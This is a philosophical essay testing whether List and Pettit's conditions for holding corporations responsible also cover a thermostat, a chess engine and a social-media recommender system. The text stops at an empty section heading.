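# Do the Conditions for Holding Corporations Responsible Also Admit Simple Machines?

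## The three conditions and the charge that they admit too much

Philosophers of corporate responsibility ask whether an organisation itself can deserve blame, as well as the people who work in it. Christian List and Philip Pettit, who developed a theory of group agents together, think that some organisations can. They base this view on three general conditions that a person or a company must meet before blame makes sense. Because the conditions don't require a human body or human feelings, a company can meet them, but one might worry that quite simple machines meet them too.

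Pettit's leading example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a car ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. List (2019) recounts in *Group Responsibility* that an inquiry found very bad safety standards at the operating company, Townsend Thoresen, and that a commentator wrote of a "disease of sloppiness" running from top to bottom. Yet no individual bore legal responsibility on a scale that matched the deaths. Pettit claims that in a case like this the company could be fully responsible even if no individual in it was.

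Such a shortfall is called a responsibility gap. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) adapts a definition from Johannes Himmelreich, on which a gap exists when something that can act, but does not count as responsible, does X, nobody else is fully responsible for X, and a normal human being who did X would have been. List rightly denies that such a gap is enough to show that the company is guilty. A gap is a reason to look for a further culprit, but it doesn't prove that there is one. A hurricane, for example, can do enormous damage for which no human is responsible, and the hurricane is still not to blame. Pettit and List therefore need an independent test of what can be a culprit, and the three conditions are meant to supply it.

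The conditions test whether an agent is fit to be held responsible, meaning that it is a proper target of blame or praise for a choice. Pettit separates this from two less demanding relations, causing a harm and having to answer for it. A dog that soils the carpet caused the stain, but few people think it deserves blame in any serious sense. The parent of a seventeen-year-old may have to answer for what the child does without being responsible for it as the child is. Both relations are easy to find around machines. A faulty boiler burns down a house, and under strict liability its owner pays even without being at fault. Blame goes further than either relation, since on Pettit's account the person who blames takes the stance of a creditor who is owed at least an apology.

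### Three wordings

Pettit took the conditions from the Christian catechism, which requires grave matter, full knowledge of the guilt and full consent of the will for a serious sin. He made them secular in 2007. List and Pettit reworded them in their book *Group Agency* (2011), and List has since rearranged them. Dai (2024) reproduces the 2011 passage in *Beyond Personhood*.

| | Pettit, 2007 | List and Pettit, 2011 | List, 2021 |
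|---|---|---|---|
| The choice | Value relevance: an autonomous agent faces a choice in which it may do something good or bad, right or wrong | Normative significance: the agent faces a choice in which it may do something good or bad, right or wrong | No separate condition |
| The judgment | Value judgment: the agent has the understanding and the evidence to judge the relative value of the options | Judgmental capacity: the agent has the understanding and the evidence to make normative judgments about the options | Moral agency: the agent can make normative judgments about its choices and respond appropriately to them. Knowledge: it has, or can reasonably get, the information this takes |
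| The control | Value sensitivity: the agent has the control to choose on the basis of its value judgments | Relevant control: the agent has the control to choose between the options | Control: the agent has the control to choose between its options |

The versions differ most in where they put the link between judging and choosing. Pettit makes it part of control. List moves it to moral agency, his term for being an intentional agent (a system that represents the world, has goals and acts on both) that can also judge right and wrong and act on the judgment. The 2011 wording, taken literally, puts the link in neither place, so a system could meet the conditions even if the part that judged its options had no connection to the part that chose between them. List and Pettit are very unlikely to have meant this. Dai reads relevant control as requiring that the agent can act on its judgments,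 and Pettit says explicitly in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* that the agent must be able to choose as its judgment requires, and to do so because the judgment requires it. Relevant control makes the most sense when read this way.

Pettit assumes that the three conditions are jointly sufficient as well as individually necessary, reasoning that any agent who met them would intuitively be a perfectly good candidate for blame or praise. Someone who meets them only in part may be partly responsible. List also assumes joint sufficiency, and repeats the assumption in 2021 with the hedge "perhaps after suitable fine-tuning".

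This assumption matters because calling the conditions sufficient means that everything that meets them is fit to be held responsible. One clear counterexample would therefore refute the claim, however well the conditions sort human beings and firms. The hedge allows for a repair, but someone would have to say what it is.

### The overgeneration argument

The three conditions are functional. They concern what a system does and how its states are connected, regardless of what it is made of. Pettit relies on this when he counts companies as agents. A company works through psychological adjustments among its members and an animal works through biology, but for him it is enough that both fit the functional profile. His own introductory example of an agent is a small robot that sets fallen bottles upright. List goes further and suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence,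 with social rather than electronic hardware. So neither Pettit nor List can exclude a system just because it is a machine.

That opens the way to an argument with three premises:

1. Whatever meets normative significance, judgmental capacity and relevant control is fit to be held responsible for its choice.
2. A given machine meets all three, in the same sense in which a well-organised corporation meets them.
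3. That machine is not fit to be held responsible.

The premises cannot all be true. If the last two hold for some machine, the conditions admit too much, because something that meets them is plainly not responsible. The phrase "in the same sense" matters because without it List and Pettit could reply that the machine judges only in a manner of speaking. But sceptics about corporate responsibility make the same complaint about companies, so any standard that excludes the machine has to be one that companies can meet.

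A defender of the conditions can deny that the machine meets them. The machine probably meets the condition of normative significance, because that condition concerns the situation more than the agent. Pettit himself remarks that any autonomous agent will sooner or later face options that differ in value. A more popular reply, that a machine lacks control because it only runs its program, is not open to Pettit or List. Pettit explains control as a disposition to respond reliably to normative considerations, and denies that it requires a will that intervenes in the causal chain. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, likewise argues that an AI system's free will would not depend on its algorithms being indeterministic or its behaviour unpredictable. The defender must therefore argue mainly that the machine lacks judgmental capacity. List denies this capacity to animals, which pursue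 goals but do not judge right and wrong, and in 2021 he also saw "a big gap" between goal-directed AI systems and moral agents.

The defender can instead accept that the machine is fit to be held responsible and give up the third premise. List does this in principle for some possible machines. He argues that if companies can be fit to be held responsible, so can AI systems, though he does not claim that any existing system is. The philosopher Frank Martela goes further on the related question of free will. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he examined two agents powered by large language models and concluded that generative AI has goal-directed agency, genuine choice and control over its actions. Free will of that kind does not include judging right and wrong, so it is not enough to make a system fit for blame. A machine's responsibility is also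 harder to accept the simpler the machine is, because it implies that the machine could owe somebody an apology.

The remaining option is to amend the conditions, which gives up the first premise as it stands. This risks undergeneration, or excluding something that should count. An extra necessary condition can only remove candidates, and it may also remove some that should stay. Requiring a living body would exclude every machine, but also the ferry company. Requiring an agent to be able to state the principle behind each of its decisions would exclude many ordinary adults, and nobody concludes that they can't be blamed.

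### Two readings of judgment

List and Pettit leave open how much it takes to make a normative judgment. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) traces this problem to the structure of their theory, objecting that they start from a functional model of agency and then simply add practical reasoning and critical reflection, without settling how these additions fit with the model.

Readings of judgment range from weak to strong, though these labels are not List's or Pettit's. On the weak reading, a system judges if an internal state sorts its options into permitted and forbidden and guides its behaviour accordingly. On the strong reading, it must also apply norms to unfamiliar cases, consider objections, revise its view and give reasons.

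List can be quoted in support of either a weak or a stronger reading of the conditions. His definition of moral agency requires judgments about what is permissible and a capacity to respond to them, and he lists pre-programmed moral constraints among the ways to engineer it, which suggests the weak reading. But he also argues that no list of instructions could prepare a self-driving car for every situation, so the car must assess new situations for itself. And he says that AI systems would have to be conversable to be full-blown moral agents.

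Conversability, Pettit's term for being open to challenge by reasons and able to answer with reasons, is the best textual ground for the strong reading. Pettit explains it by distinguishing between reporting an attitude and avowing it. Someone who only reports an intention can later say that the evidence about their own mind misled them. Someone who avows it ("I'll be there") gives up that excuse, because they are making up their mind, not describing it. They can still say they changed their mind, unless they promised. Companies avow and promise through authorised spokespersons. When the proper officers sign for a loan, disaffected shareholders cannot claim that the officers got the company's intention wrong, since the signing made it the company's intention. Pettit calls robots and animals, by contrast, "mute beings".

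*Groups with minds of their own making* describes personhood in Pettit's sense from two sides: outwardly, a person can speak for itself, and inwardly it can make up its mind, which takes some control over how it forms and revises its attitudes. In *Minds that speak assume responsibility for what they do*, Pettit adds a condition on blame. Whoever criticises an agent assumes that it shares the relevant value judgments and will understand that the criticism charges it with a failure.

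Taking votes is not enough to give a company this capacity. Suppose three directors must decide whether a new route would be profitable, whether the crew could run it safely, and whether both are true. One thinks it would be profitable but unsafe, another thinks it would be safe but unprofitable, and the third thinks it would be both profitable and safe. A majority then votes that the route would be profitable, a majority votes that it would be safe, and a majority votes that it would not be both. The board's views are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. Pettit uses a schematic case of this form to argue that no mechanical voting rule is enough. The members have to check the results for consistency and correct them, for instance by testing each vote against earlier ones and looking for a compromise. The company may end up with a view that most of its directors reject,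 which is why Pettit says that it has a mind of its own.

An example shows how the two readings differ. Suppose a locked medicine cabinet on a hospital ward has a controller that marks any request above a daily dose as forbidden and keeps the door shut. One night a nurse requests more for a dying patient in severe pain, with a doctor's approval by telephone, and the door stays shut. On the weak reading, the cabinet has made a judgment, since it sorted the request and the sorting controlled the lock. On the strong reading, it has made no judgment, because neither the patient's pain nor the doctor's approval could affect what it did, and it cannot explain the refusal to the nurse. A pharmacist applying the same limit might refuse all the same requests on ordinary nights, but can also listen to the nurse's objection, ask what the limit is for, and either hand over the drug or explain the refusal.

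The strong reading is harder to accept when the pharmacist is replaced by a hospital. A hospital with a working appeals procedure passes, but one whose staff apply the limit with nobody authorised to hear an objection is, as an organisation, not much better than the cabinet. The ferry company raises the same difficulty. On Pettit's account, an agent that has the relevant capacity and fails to use it deserves blame, while an agent that lacks the capacity is exempt. If Townsend Thoresen was so badly organised that it could not take up a safety complaint, its disorganisation would excuse it. List sees the problem and answers that regulation should keep a company that falls short of the conditions from running a ferry service. That may well be good policy, but it leaves such a company blameless for the sinking.

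Even the hospital with an appeals procedure can take up objections only because people in it can. A referee suggested to List that an organisation's conversability merely derives from that of its members, and that an AI system has no members to derive it from. List replies that conversability at the level of the whole is what counts, and that different mechanisms could produce it. This reply defends the corporation's conversability, but it also means that machines can't be excluded for having no members. A machine that could answer objections as the hospital does would also qualify, whatever produced its answers.

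## The thermostat: agency without moral judgment

A household thermostat cannot answer an objection, and nobody seriously blames one for a cold room. But some writers hold that a thermostat has beliefs and goals, which would make it a very simple agent. If beliefs and goals were enough to meet the three conditions, the thermostat would be responsible too.

### Beliefs about the room

The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) states the claim most bluntly in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*: "Machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". His thermostat turns the heating on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribes three possible beliefs to it (the room is too cold, the room is too hot, the room is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no beliefs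 to it about the weather, its own beliefs, or even whether the heating is on.

McCarthy admits that nobody needs this vocabulary to understand a thermostat, and that he insists on it partly to provoke. His serious reason is that thermostats differ in how they measure temperature, but the same description in terms of beliefs and a goal fits them all. The description can also help find faults. When the upstairs of his house got too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. The cause was a stuck valve, and neither thermostat was mistaken. The system had no way to register that it had failed to shut off the water.

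He also limits the claim by ascribing mental qualities one at a time, so that something can have a belief without having a whole mind. On his view, a thermostat can believe that the room is too cold without understanding the concept "too cold", since those are the words of the people describing it.

The philosopher John Searle found even this absurd. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he says that people speak metaphorically of thermostats perceiving things because tools are extensions of human purposes. A real belief, he says, would have content that could be true or false, and it could be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or rational. He acknowledges that he is not arguing against McCarthy. For him, the study of the mind starts from facts such as that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that implies otherwise is false. The overgeneration argument has the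 same form, but it concerns responsibility instead of belief.

Searle's list is a weaker objection than it seems, because McCarthy never claimed that a thermostat could be anxious or dogmatic. In a short reply, *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy compares the beliefs of thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system just to count sets with at most one member, but a number system without 0 and 1 would be strange. He also denies that light switches and telephones have beliefs. As an example of ascribing a belief to a thermostat, he says a child can understand that holding a candle under it will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. The example also meets part of Searle's demand, because it shows that the thermostat's state can be wrong about the room.

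The philosopher Daniel Dennett is closer to McCarthy, but he says more about what the thermostat lacks. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes predicting behaviour by taking the intentional stance, which means treating a system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Any system for which this yields many reliable predictions is, for him, a believer in the fullest sense. He considers the objection that a lectern would then qualify, since one could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He answers that the stance gives no predictive power here, because everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put.

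The thermostat is a better candidate for having beliefs than the lectern, but Dennett thinks that even the belief "the room is too cold" is too much to attribute to it, since it has no concept of heat or of a room. The same mechanism, attached to other equipment, could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. So he proposes to describe its belief as "the A is too F", with the letters standing for whatever it is connected to.

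Dennett then adds to the device step by step. He gives it an eye that can pick out shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December. He lets it choose its fuel, buy from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs that the system could do, until in practice only one interpretation of its states is left. At that point Dennett is willing to say that it has beliefs about heat and the particular room it heats. He sees "no magic moment" between the simple thermostat and a system that really represents its surroundings, only very large differences of degree.

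### Whether it is an agent

List defines an intentional agent by three features. First, it has representational states, which encode how it takes things to be. A thermostat has a sensor, such as a metal strip that bends as it warms, and the candle shows that the sensor can misrepresent the room. Second, an agent has motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be. In a thermostat, the set temperature is such a state. Someone else chose it, but List doesn't think that an agent's origin makes its actions someone else's. Parents do a great deal to shape their children, but the grown children's actions are still their own. Third, an agent can act on both kinds of state. The thermostat compares the reading with the setting and switches the boiler, and changing either can change what it does.

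Read literally, the definition counts the thermostat as an agent. List might disagree, since he remarks that some systems with limited capacities may be best viewed as advanced tools. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) gives a clearer reason to hesitate, which is that an agent must pursue its goal flexibly, across circumstances that vary in more than one small respect. He thinks it implausible to call a sunflower an agent because, although it reliably turns to follow the sun, it only has to adjust to the sun's angle.

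By contrast, Pettit's small tabletop robot, which sets fallen bottles upright, has to cope with a good deal of variation. Its receptors scan the table, and when a bottle is on its side, the robot has to roll up to it, grasp it and lift it, adjusting to its size, shape, distance and direction. It can fail because bad lighting makes it misjudge where the bottle is, or because it finds the bottle but knocks it off the table. Pettit counts the robot as an agent because in normal conditions it reliably forms accurate representations and acts on them. But he doesn't count a group of bathers who form a human chain to save a drowning child. Each bather is an agent, but the group has no settled way of deciding what it would do if the child were on a crumbling cliff instead.

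The thermostat detects one quantity and operates one switch, so it is probably closer to the sunflower than to the robot. The exact threshold for agency matters little here, because Pettit and List already count the robot, a simple machine, as an agent.

Dennett and List disagree about what makes such verdicts true. For Dennett, to be an agent is to be usefully predictable as one. People are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact, so agency isn't a matter of opinion. List calls views of this kind interpretivist and prefers a realist one. For List, a system is an agent because it has the three marks, and successful prediction is good evidence that it has them.

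Suppose a heater runs on a clock, and in a steady climate its hours happen to keep a room at 20 degrees. A visitor could predict its behaviour for weeks by supposing that it wants the room at 20. On List's view, the visitor has some evidence of agency but is mistaken, because nothing in the heater represents the temperature. Dennett can also call the visitor mistaken, but his reason would be that the predictions would fail as soon as somebody opened a window. The two views will often agree in practice, particularly as Dennett thinks that only systems with the right sort of internal organisation can pass any demanding form of his test.

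The thermostat is an awkward case for both McCarthy and List. According to *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, an animal seeks food in many different ways, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours, so saying that it wants food groups together facts that chemistry doesn't. A wiring diagram, however, covers everything that a single thermostat does. McCarthy can point out that thermostats of different designs have only the belief description in common, but that is more a reason to describe the whole class in this way than to describe any one thermostat in this way. List defends the agency of companies by arguing that social science can't explain their behaviour without it, and that argument can't be made for a thermostat.

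We can ask whether a thermostat is responsible without first settling whether it is an agent. If it is not an agent, it fails the conditions for responsibility, which apply only to agents. Assuming that it is an agent is the more demanding test.

### On a neonatal ward

Suppose a hospital lets one such thermostat control the heating on a neonatal ward, where premature babies can die of cold. One night somebody leaves a lamp on next to the sensor. The sensor registers a warm room, the heating stays off, the ward cools, and a baby dies.

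Whether the thermostat meets the condition of normative significance depends on what counts as facing a choice. Having serious effects isn't enough, since a roof tile that falls on someone doesn't face a choice. Facing a choice also requires being an agent with options. But if the thermostat is an agent, and its options are turning the heating on or off, then those options differ enormously in value, and the thermostat seems to meet the condition.

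The thermostat can face this choice even though it registers nothing about babies. People can also face morally significant choices without noticing, as a nurse does when she gives a patient the contents of a mislabelled bottle. If she is blameless, that is because she had no way of knowing what was in the bottle, and the judgment condition already covers this by requiring understanding and evidence. Adding awareness to the first condition would test for the same thing twice.

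Strangely, on this reading, the thermostat stops facing morally significant choices if the hospital moves it to a linen store, although nothing inside it has changed. This is acceptable as long as the other conditions depend on what is inside the thermostat.

The thermostat on the ward fails the condition of judgmental capacity. It lacks the evidence needed to judge its options, because it detects only the temperature, just as it would in the linen store. It also lacks the required understanding, even on the weak reading, because its states classify temperatures, not options. "Too cold" describes the room, and no state marks leaving the heating off as forbidden.

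The state that makes the thermostat turn the heating on may in effect rule out leaving it off, but that doesn't amount to judging that leaving it off is forbidden. Every agent's goals lead it to take some options and pass over others. If passing over an option counted as judging it forbidden, every intentional agent would be a moral agent, and List's distinction between the two would disappear. The medicine cabinet described earlier comes closer to judging, since its controller marked certain requests as forbidden.

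Even the generous theories of belief give no good reason to say that the thermostat judges it wrong to let babies get cold. McCarthy prefers the ascription with the fewest beliefs that still accounts for the behaviour, and the goal about temperature already accounts for all of it. By the standard that Dennett applies to the lectern, the moral belief adds no predictive power, and it would even produce false predictions. If every baby on the ward had a fever and needed cooler air, a carer would turn the heating down, but the thermostat would keep the ward at the same temperature.

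Dennett's additions would not change this. An improved thermostat could treat a nurse's remark that a baby was dangerously cold as evidence about the temperature. It would know much more about heat and have more ways of producing it, but none of the additions would enable it to judge whether it ought to produce heat.

On the strong reading, the thermostat clearly fails the condition, because it has no norms to apply to an unfamiliar case and no reasons to give. The nurse can change what it does by turning the dial or moving the lamp, but not by objecting.

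The thermostat has control only in the sense that its connection to the boiler works. It can't choose in the light of its judgments, as Pettit requires, because it makes none. Even if a working connection were enough for control, the thermostat would fail the judgment condition, so it would not be a counterexample to the account. A better candidate for blame is whoever at the hospital approved running the ward's heating from a single sensor.

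List and Pettit treat a much larger class of agents, non-human animals, in the same way. List groups simple robots with them, holding that something with a minimal form of agency is not responsible merely because it causes damage. Doubts about agency can't explain why a dog isn't responsible, since a dog is far more flexible than the tabletop robot. Even Searle, who denies that the thermostat has beliefs, finds it natural to ascribe intentional states to dogs and apes. List's reason is that people can affect an animal causally but can't influence it by giving it normative reasons, and that the animal can't justify what it has done.

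An insect colony is a closer parallel to a company than a thermostat is. Pettit describes an ant colony or a beehive as acting for goals as a single agent would, coping with changes in nest sites, food sources and enemies. The colony is a group agent, but it makes no normative judgments, so by List's reasoning it can't be blamed for anything. Being a group agent therefore isn't enough to make a company fit to be held responsible. The thermostat gives no reason to think that the account's liberal view of agency makes it liberal about responsibility too.

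The exclusion of animals makes the weak reading harder to defend, though. A well-trained dog left alone with a roast may start towards it, stop and lie down. Something in the dog seems to mark taking the roast as forbidden and to hold the dog back, which is about all the weak reading requires. This is so even if the dog merely expects a scolding, because the weak reading places no condition on where the mark came from. List excludes animals without making an exception for trained ones, so he seems to need a more demanding reading of judgment.

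## The chess engine: ranking options without judging right and wrong

A thermostat registers a temperature, while a chess engine compares the moves open to it and plays the one it rates highest. The engine is therefore a better candidate for having judgment. The philosopher John Danley brought chess computers into the debate about corporate responsibility early, in a 1980 article attacking Peter French's claim that corporations are "full-fledged moral persons". The article was reprinted in 1984 as *Corporate moral agency: the case for anthropological bigotry*.

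French bases his case on intentions. According to lecture notes on his *Corporate Moral Agency*, he holds that every corporation has an internal decision structure, consisting of a chart of who decides what and rules for recognising a decision as the corporation's own. He compares this structure to the pieces and rules of chess. If an act fits the corporation's established policy, French says that the corporation did it for its own reasons, out of a corporate desire and belief. Axeman (1990), in *The Duo-Dimensionality of Corporate Responsibility*, reads him as holding that anything that is an intentional agent is therefore a moral person.

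Danley replies that French has changed the meaning of "intend". According to lecture notes on Danley's *Corporate Moral Agency*, French claims to use the word in the same way for corporations and biological people, but corporations intend in a very different sense. In that sense, plants, animals and machines might also have intentions, including Danley's example of a chess computer. If intending were enough for moral personhood, the computer would be a moral person. Danley thinks that a corporation is "more like a machine than an organism", and that moral concern should be directed at the people who design and operate it.

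Comparing corporations with machines can easily lead to bad arguments. Donaldson (2019) criticises an early argument that corporations have no responsibilities because they are not people and so are like machines or stones. As he says, this is a fallacy, because something that is not a human person can still have some of the features of one. Danley doesn't depend on this fallacy, because he uses the chess computer to show what else would pass French's own test. Some writers on AI have since made the comparison in the opposite direction, suggesting that the grounds for holding corporations responsible could also help in thinking about AI. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) examine this suggestion.

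French could use a test from McCarthy to deny that he has changed the meaning of "intention", but the chess computer would pass it too. McCarthy thinks it is legitimate to ascribe an intention to a machine when this expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. Workers learn much the same from "the company intends to close the plant" as they would if the plant had a single owner, and the computer's opponent learns just as much from "the computer intends to trap my bishop".

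A better reply is to accept that corporations and chess computers both have intentions but deny that this is enough for responsibility. French can't say this without giving up the view that Axeman ascribes to him, but Pettit and List can. Pettit already counts a simple robot, though not a plant, as an agent, and he uses further conditions to determine which agents are responsible. Danley would therefore have to show, against Pettit and List, that the chess computer can also make normative judgments.

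### How an engine picks a move

A chess engine needs a way to score positions and look ahead. Its evaluation function gives each position a number, which is positive if the engine has the better position. In a simple version, a pawn counts for 1, a knight or bishop for 3, a rook for 5 and a queen for 9, with adjustments for features such as a trapped piece. In many modern engines, a neural network produces the number. The search tries each possible move, each reply to it, and so on, as far as time allows.

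Suppose the two sides are level and the engine is considering two moves. Move A takes the opponent's queen, which puts the score at +9. But the opponent can reply by taking the engine's queen and trapping one of its knights, and the score falls to 9 − 9 − 3 = −3. Move B only wins a pawn, but after the best reply the engine is still at +1. An engine that looks only at its own move would play A, but one that also looks at the replies would play B.

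If E(m, r) is the score after move m and reply r, the engine values the move at

V(m) = the lowest value of E(m, r) over all replies r

and plays the move with the highest V. It uses the lowest value because it assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the engine. Here V(A) = −3 and V(B) = +1. A deeper search repeats the procedure, taking the highest value wherever it is the engine's turn and the lowest wherever it is the opponent's. It can also save work. Once the engine knows that B guarantees +1, it can drop A as soon as it finds the reply that leaves −3, because no other reply could raise A's value.

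The engine represents its options, their consequences, and how another player would respond. Anyone can also state the reason it prefers B, which is that taking the queen means losing a knight.

### Good moves and right actions

Pettit's 2007 wording requires the understanding and evidence to judge the relative value of the options. On a literal reading, the engine seems to do this better than any human player. Chess players also describe moves in evaluative terms, such as good, bad or mistaken. The 2011 wording sounds more demanding because it requires normative judgments, but even "you ought to castle now" is normative in a sense.

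A good chess move is good relative to the goal of winning the game, so a different goal would make different moves good. In losing chess, a variant in which players win by getting rid of all their pieces, giving away the queen can be an excellent move. A programmer could adapt the engine to this game by changing the rules and reversing the values of the pieces. The engine would then favour moves it used to rank last, without having revised any judgement.

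The judgment that cheating is wrong does not depend on the player's goal. A player who badly wants to win and knows that cheating would work can still believe it is wrong, and that judgment counts against cheating however well it would serve the goal. Nothing in the engine could count against a winning move in this way, because the engine compares legal moves only by scores that measure its prospects in the game.

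The chess engine can't judge right and wrong because it can't consider whether its ranking of moves settles what it ought to do. Ranking by a score isn't itself the problem, since a utilitarian might say that moral judgment also consists in ranking options by how much welfare they produce. But utilitarians also think that welfare is the right thing to count, and they can defend this claim against critics or give it up if the critics persuade them. The engine has no view on whether winning is the right thing to count.

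Some companies may also rank options without judging right and wrong. Axeman discusses John Ladd, who saw the corporation as an amoral organisation that selects whatever actions best serve its goals, which for a large business are mainly economic. A ferry company of this kind would compare sailing schedules by profit, much as the engine compares moves by score. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List notes that economists represent firms as rational profit-maximisers. He takes this as evidence that firms make choices, but it is not evidence that they make moral judgments.

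Kenneth Goodpaster and John Matthews, whom Axeman also discusses, want corporate decisions to show both rationality and respect. Rationality involves considering alternatives and their outcomes to satisfy one's goals, and respect involves awareness of and concern for the effects on other people. The engine has something like rationality but nothing like respect. Axeman objects that these are standards for human beings and that a company can't meet them because it lacks the unity of a human mind and body. If she is right, the company and the engine both fail, so her objection doesn't distinguish them. Pettit can distinguish them if the company can judge whether a profitable schedule is too dangerous and act on that judgment.

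### Never making an illegal move

The engine might still seem to follow norms of a different kind, because it never moves a rook diagonally. Many engines first list the moves that the pieces could make and then discard any that would leave their own king open to capture. This second step sorts options into permitted and forbidden, whereas the thermostat's states sorted only temperatures. It also controls what the engine plays. The weak reading of judgment requires nothing more, so on that reading the engine does make normative judgments, though only about chess.

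One might object that the rules of chess define the game, so moving a rook diagonally doesn't count as a move, even a bad one. Danley raises a similar difficulty for French. He argues that if a corporation's decision structure, including its charter, defined which acts were the corporation's, a corporation could never act illegally. Since corporations do break the law, French needs to say that the structure settles only whose act it is, not whether the act is lawful. The engine's rules, by contrast, determine both what it can do in the game and what it may do.

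An agent can be following a rule even if it will never break it. Some players are so honest that they could never bring themselves to cheat. List discusses a similar case, Martin Luther, who allegedly said that he could do no other when the Church asked him to reaffirm or renounce his criticism of it. In List's view, Luther could have renounced it, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. The honest player likewise has the option of cheating and rejects it as wrong, whereas the engine discards an illegal move without weighing anything for or against it.

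Axeman reports that Christopher Stone expected a mature corporation to obey rules, and also to perceive, deliberate and justify its decisions. The engine obeys the rules of chess perfectly, but it can't justify obeying them. A filter that blocks harmful actions in the outside world is a harder case, because its rules at least concern something that matters morally.

### Whether the engine has control

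The engine's program determines every move, but neither Pettit nor List can treat that as a lack of control. List cannot because he holds that a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternative possibilities to choose from, and has causal control over its actions.

His argument for alternative possibilities starts from how people explain what agents do. When political scientists explain a vote, they assume that the voter has several options, evaluates them by how well they serve some goal and chooses one on that basis. Models in decision theory have the same form, and many approaches to AI use them. Anyone who explains an AI system's behaviour in this way therefore assumes that it has options. Such explanations can also show why a system did one thing rather than another. For example, we might say that the engine played B rather than A because A would have lost a knight.

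List thinks these options can exist even if the program is deterministic, because what is possible depends on the level at which one describes the system. Given the exact state of every circuit, only one next step may be possible. Describing the system as an agent leaves out most of that detail, and several actions may be compatible with what remains.

Causal control requires that the agent's own states make the difference to what it does. List's intention to vote "yes" in a committee controls the raising of his arm, because he would not raise it without the intention and would raise it in similar circumstances with the intention. B's higher score controls the engine's move in the same way. If A had scored higher, the engine would have played A, and in similar circumstances it would play B again whenever B scored highest. The engine can meet this condition even though it does nothing until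 somebody starts a game. List compares systems that wait for a prompt to hibernating animals, whose agency is only dormant.

List rejects the apparent implication that the engine has free will. He says we can also describe a chess computer as a system that passes from one board position to the next by a fixed rule, without mentioning choices or goals. This description explains the computer's behaviour equally well and is by some standards simpler, so he thinks ascribing free will to the computer, or to a thermostat, reads too much into it. But we often can't explain what human beings do without treating them as agents who choose.

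This reply works better for the thermostat than for the chess engine. The thermostat's rule fits in a sentence, but the engine's rule has to assign a move to every position, and there are too many positions to list. In practice, we would have to say that the engine plays the move with the highest score, which again refers to options and a ranking. List acknowledges this possible objection in a footnote. He also allows that an AI system could have free will if it were so complex that other explanations were infeasible in practice. A strong engine may already be such a system, since its opponents can't work out its next move from its code but can often guess it by looking for the best move.

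If List is right about the chess computer, it lacks something he considers necessary for responsibility, whether or not it can judge. But that would exclude it for being easy to explain, which is a poor basis for excluding machines in general, because more capable and complex machines are less likely to be easy to explain.

The control condition itself is unlikely to exclude any competent machine. The engine reliably plays the move it ranks highest. Like the thermostat, it fails Pettit's version of the condition only because it has no relevant judgments to act on.

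### A game with something at stake

In an ordinary game the engine doesn't face a morally significant choice either. Nobody suffers or is wronged if it plays B instead of A. But this depends on the circumstances, as it did with the thermostat on the neonatal ward. Suppose a kidnapper connects the game to the lock on a cell, so that the hostage goes free only if the engine loses. The choice between a strong move and a weak one is now morally very serious.

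The engine still plays B. It has no evidence about the hostage, because its only inputs are the position and the clock. A programmer could add an input that reports whether somebody is locked in the cell, and could lower the score of winning positions whenever somebody is. The engine would then choose losing moves, but the programmer would have made the moral judgment, and the engine would only be ranking moves by a new score. A grandmaster who knew about the lock could recognise that playing the strongest move was wrong, but the engine has no concept of wrongness to apply to a move.

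## The recommender system: morally serious effects without moral concepts

The chess engine's choice between two moves mattered morally only once a kidnapper was involved. A recommender system, the software that decides which posts a social media user sees and in what order, makes choices that matter morally in ordinary use. Like the engine, it ranks its options by a score, but its options are posts that people read, and some of them make people angrier with one another.

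### How a feed gets its order

According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, a recommender system usually removes clearly illegal content, selects candidate posts, ranks them and mixes in advertisements. Platforms make money by holding people's attention, but a program can't rank posts by that aim alone. It needs something measurable, so platforms use what users do with posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) report in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that in April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would retweet a tweet, reply to it, or linger on it for at least two minutes.

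A simple ranker multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (click weight × chance of a click) + (reply weight × chance of a reply) + (share weight × chance of a share)

A model trained on past behaviour supplies the probabilities for each user and post. The company chooses the weights, which express how much it values each kind of engagement.

Suppose the candidates are a guide to repairing a bicycle and an insult aimed at everyone who votes for a certain party. A click has a weight of 1 and a share has a weight of 5. The table gives the scores for two reply weights.

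| | Chance of a click | Chance of a reply | Chance of a share | Score if a reply counts 5 | Score if a reply counts 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle guide | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Insult | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.45 |

The recommender ranks the insult first if a reply counts 5 and the bicycle guide first if it counts 1. The order flips at a reply weight of just under 1.9, even though the posts, user and predictions stay the same. Companies have chosen weights like these. In 2021 the Washington Post reported from leaked documents that Facebook had begun in 2017 to count an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. Facebook later cut the weight of the angry face to zero.

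By List's definition, the ranker plausibly counts as an agent. Its predictions represent how users will behave, its weights set its goal, and it acts on both. It also handles far more variety than Pettit's bottle-lifting robot. But nothing in the formula represents hostility. It ranks the insult first because people reply to it, and would rank a riddle with the same probabilities just as high.

### What the order does to readers

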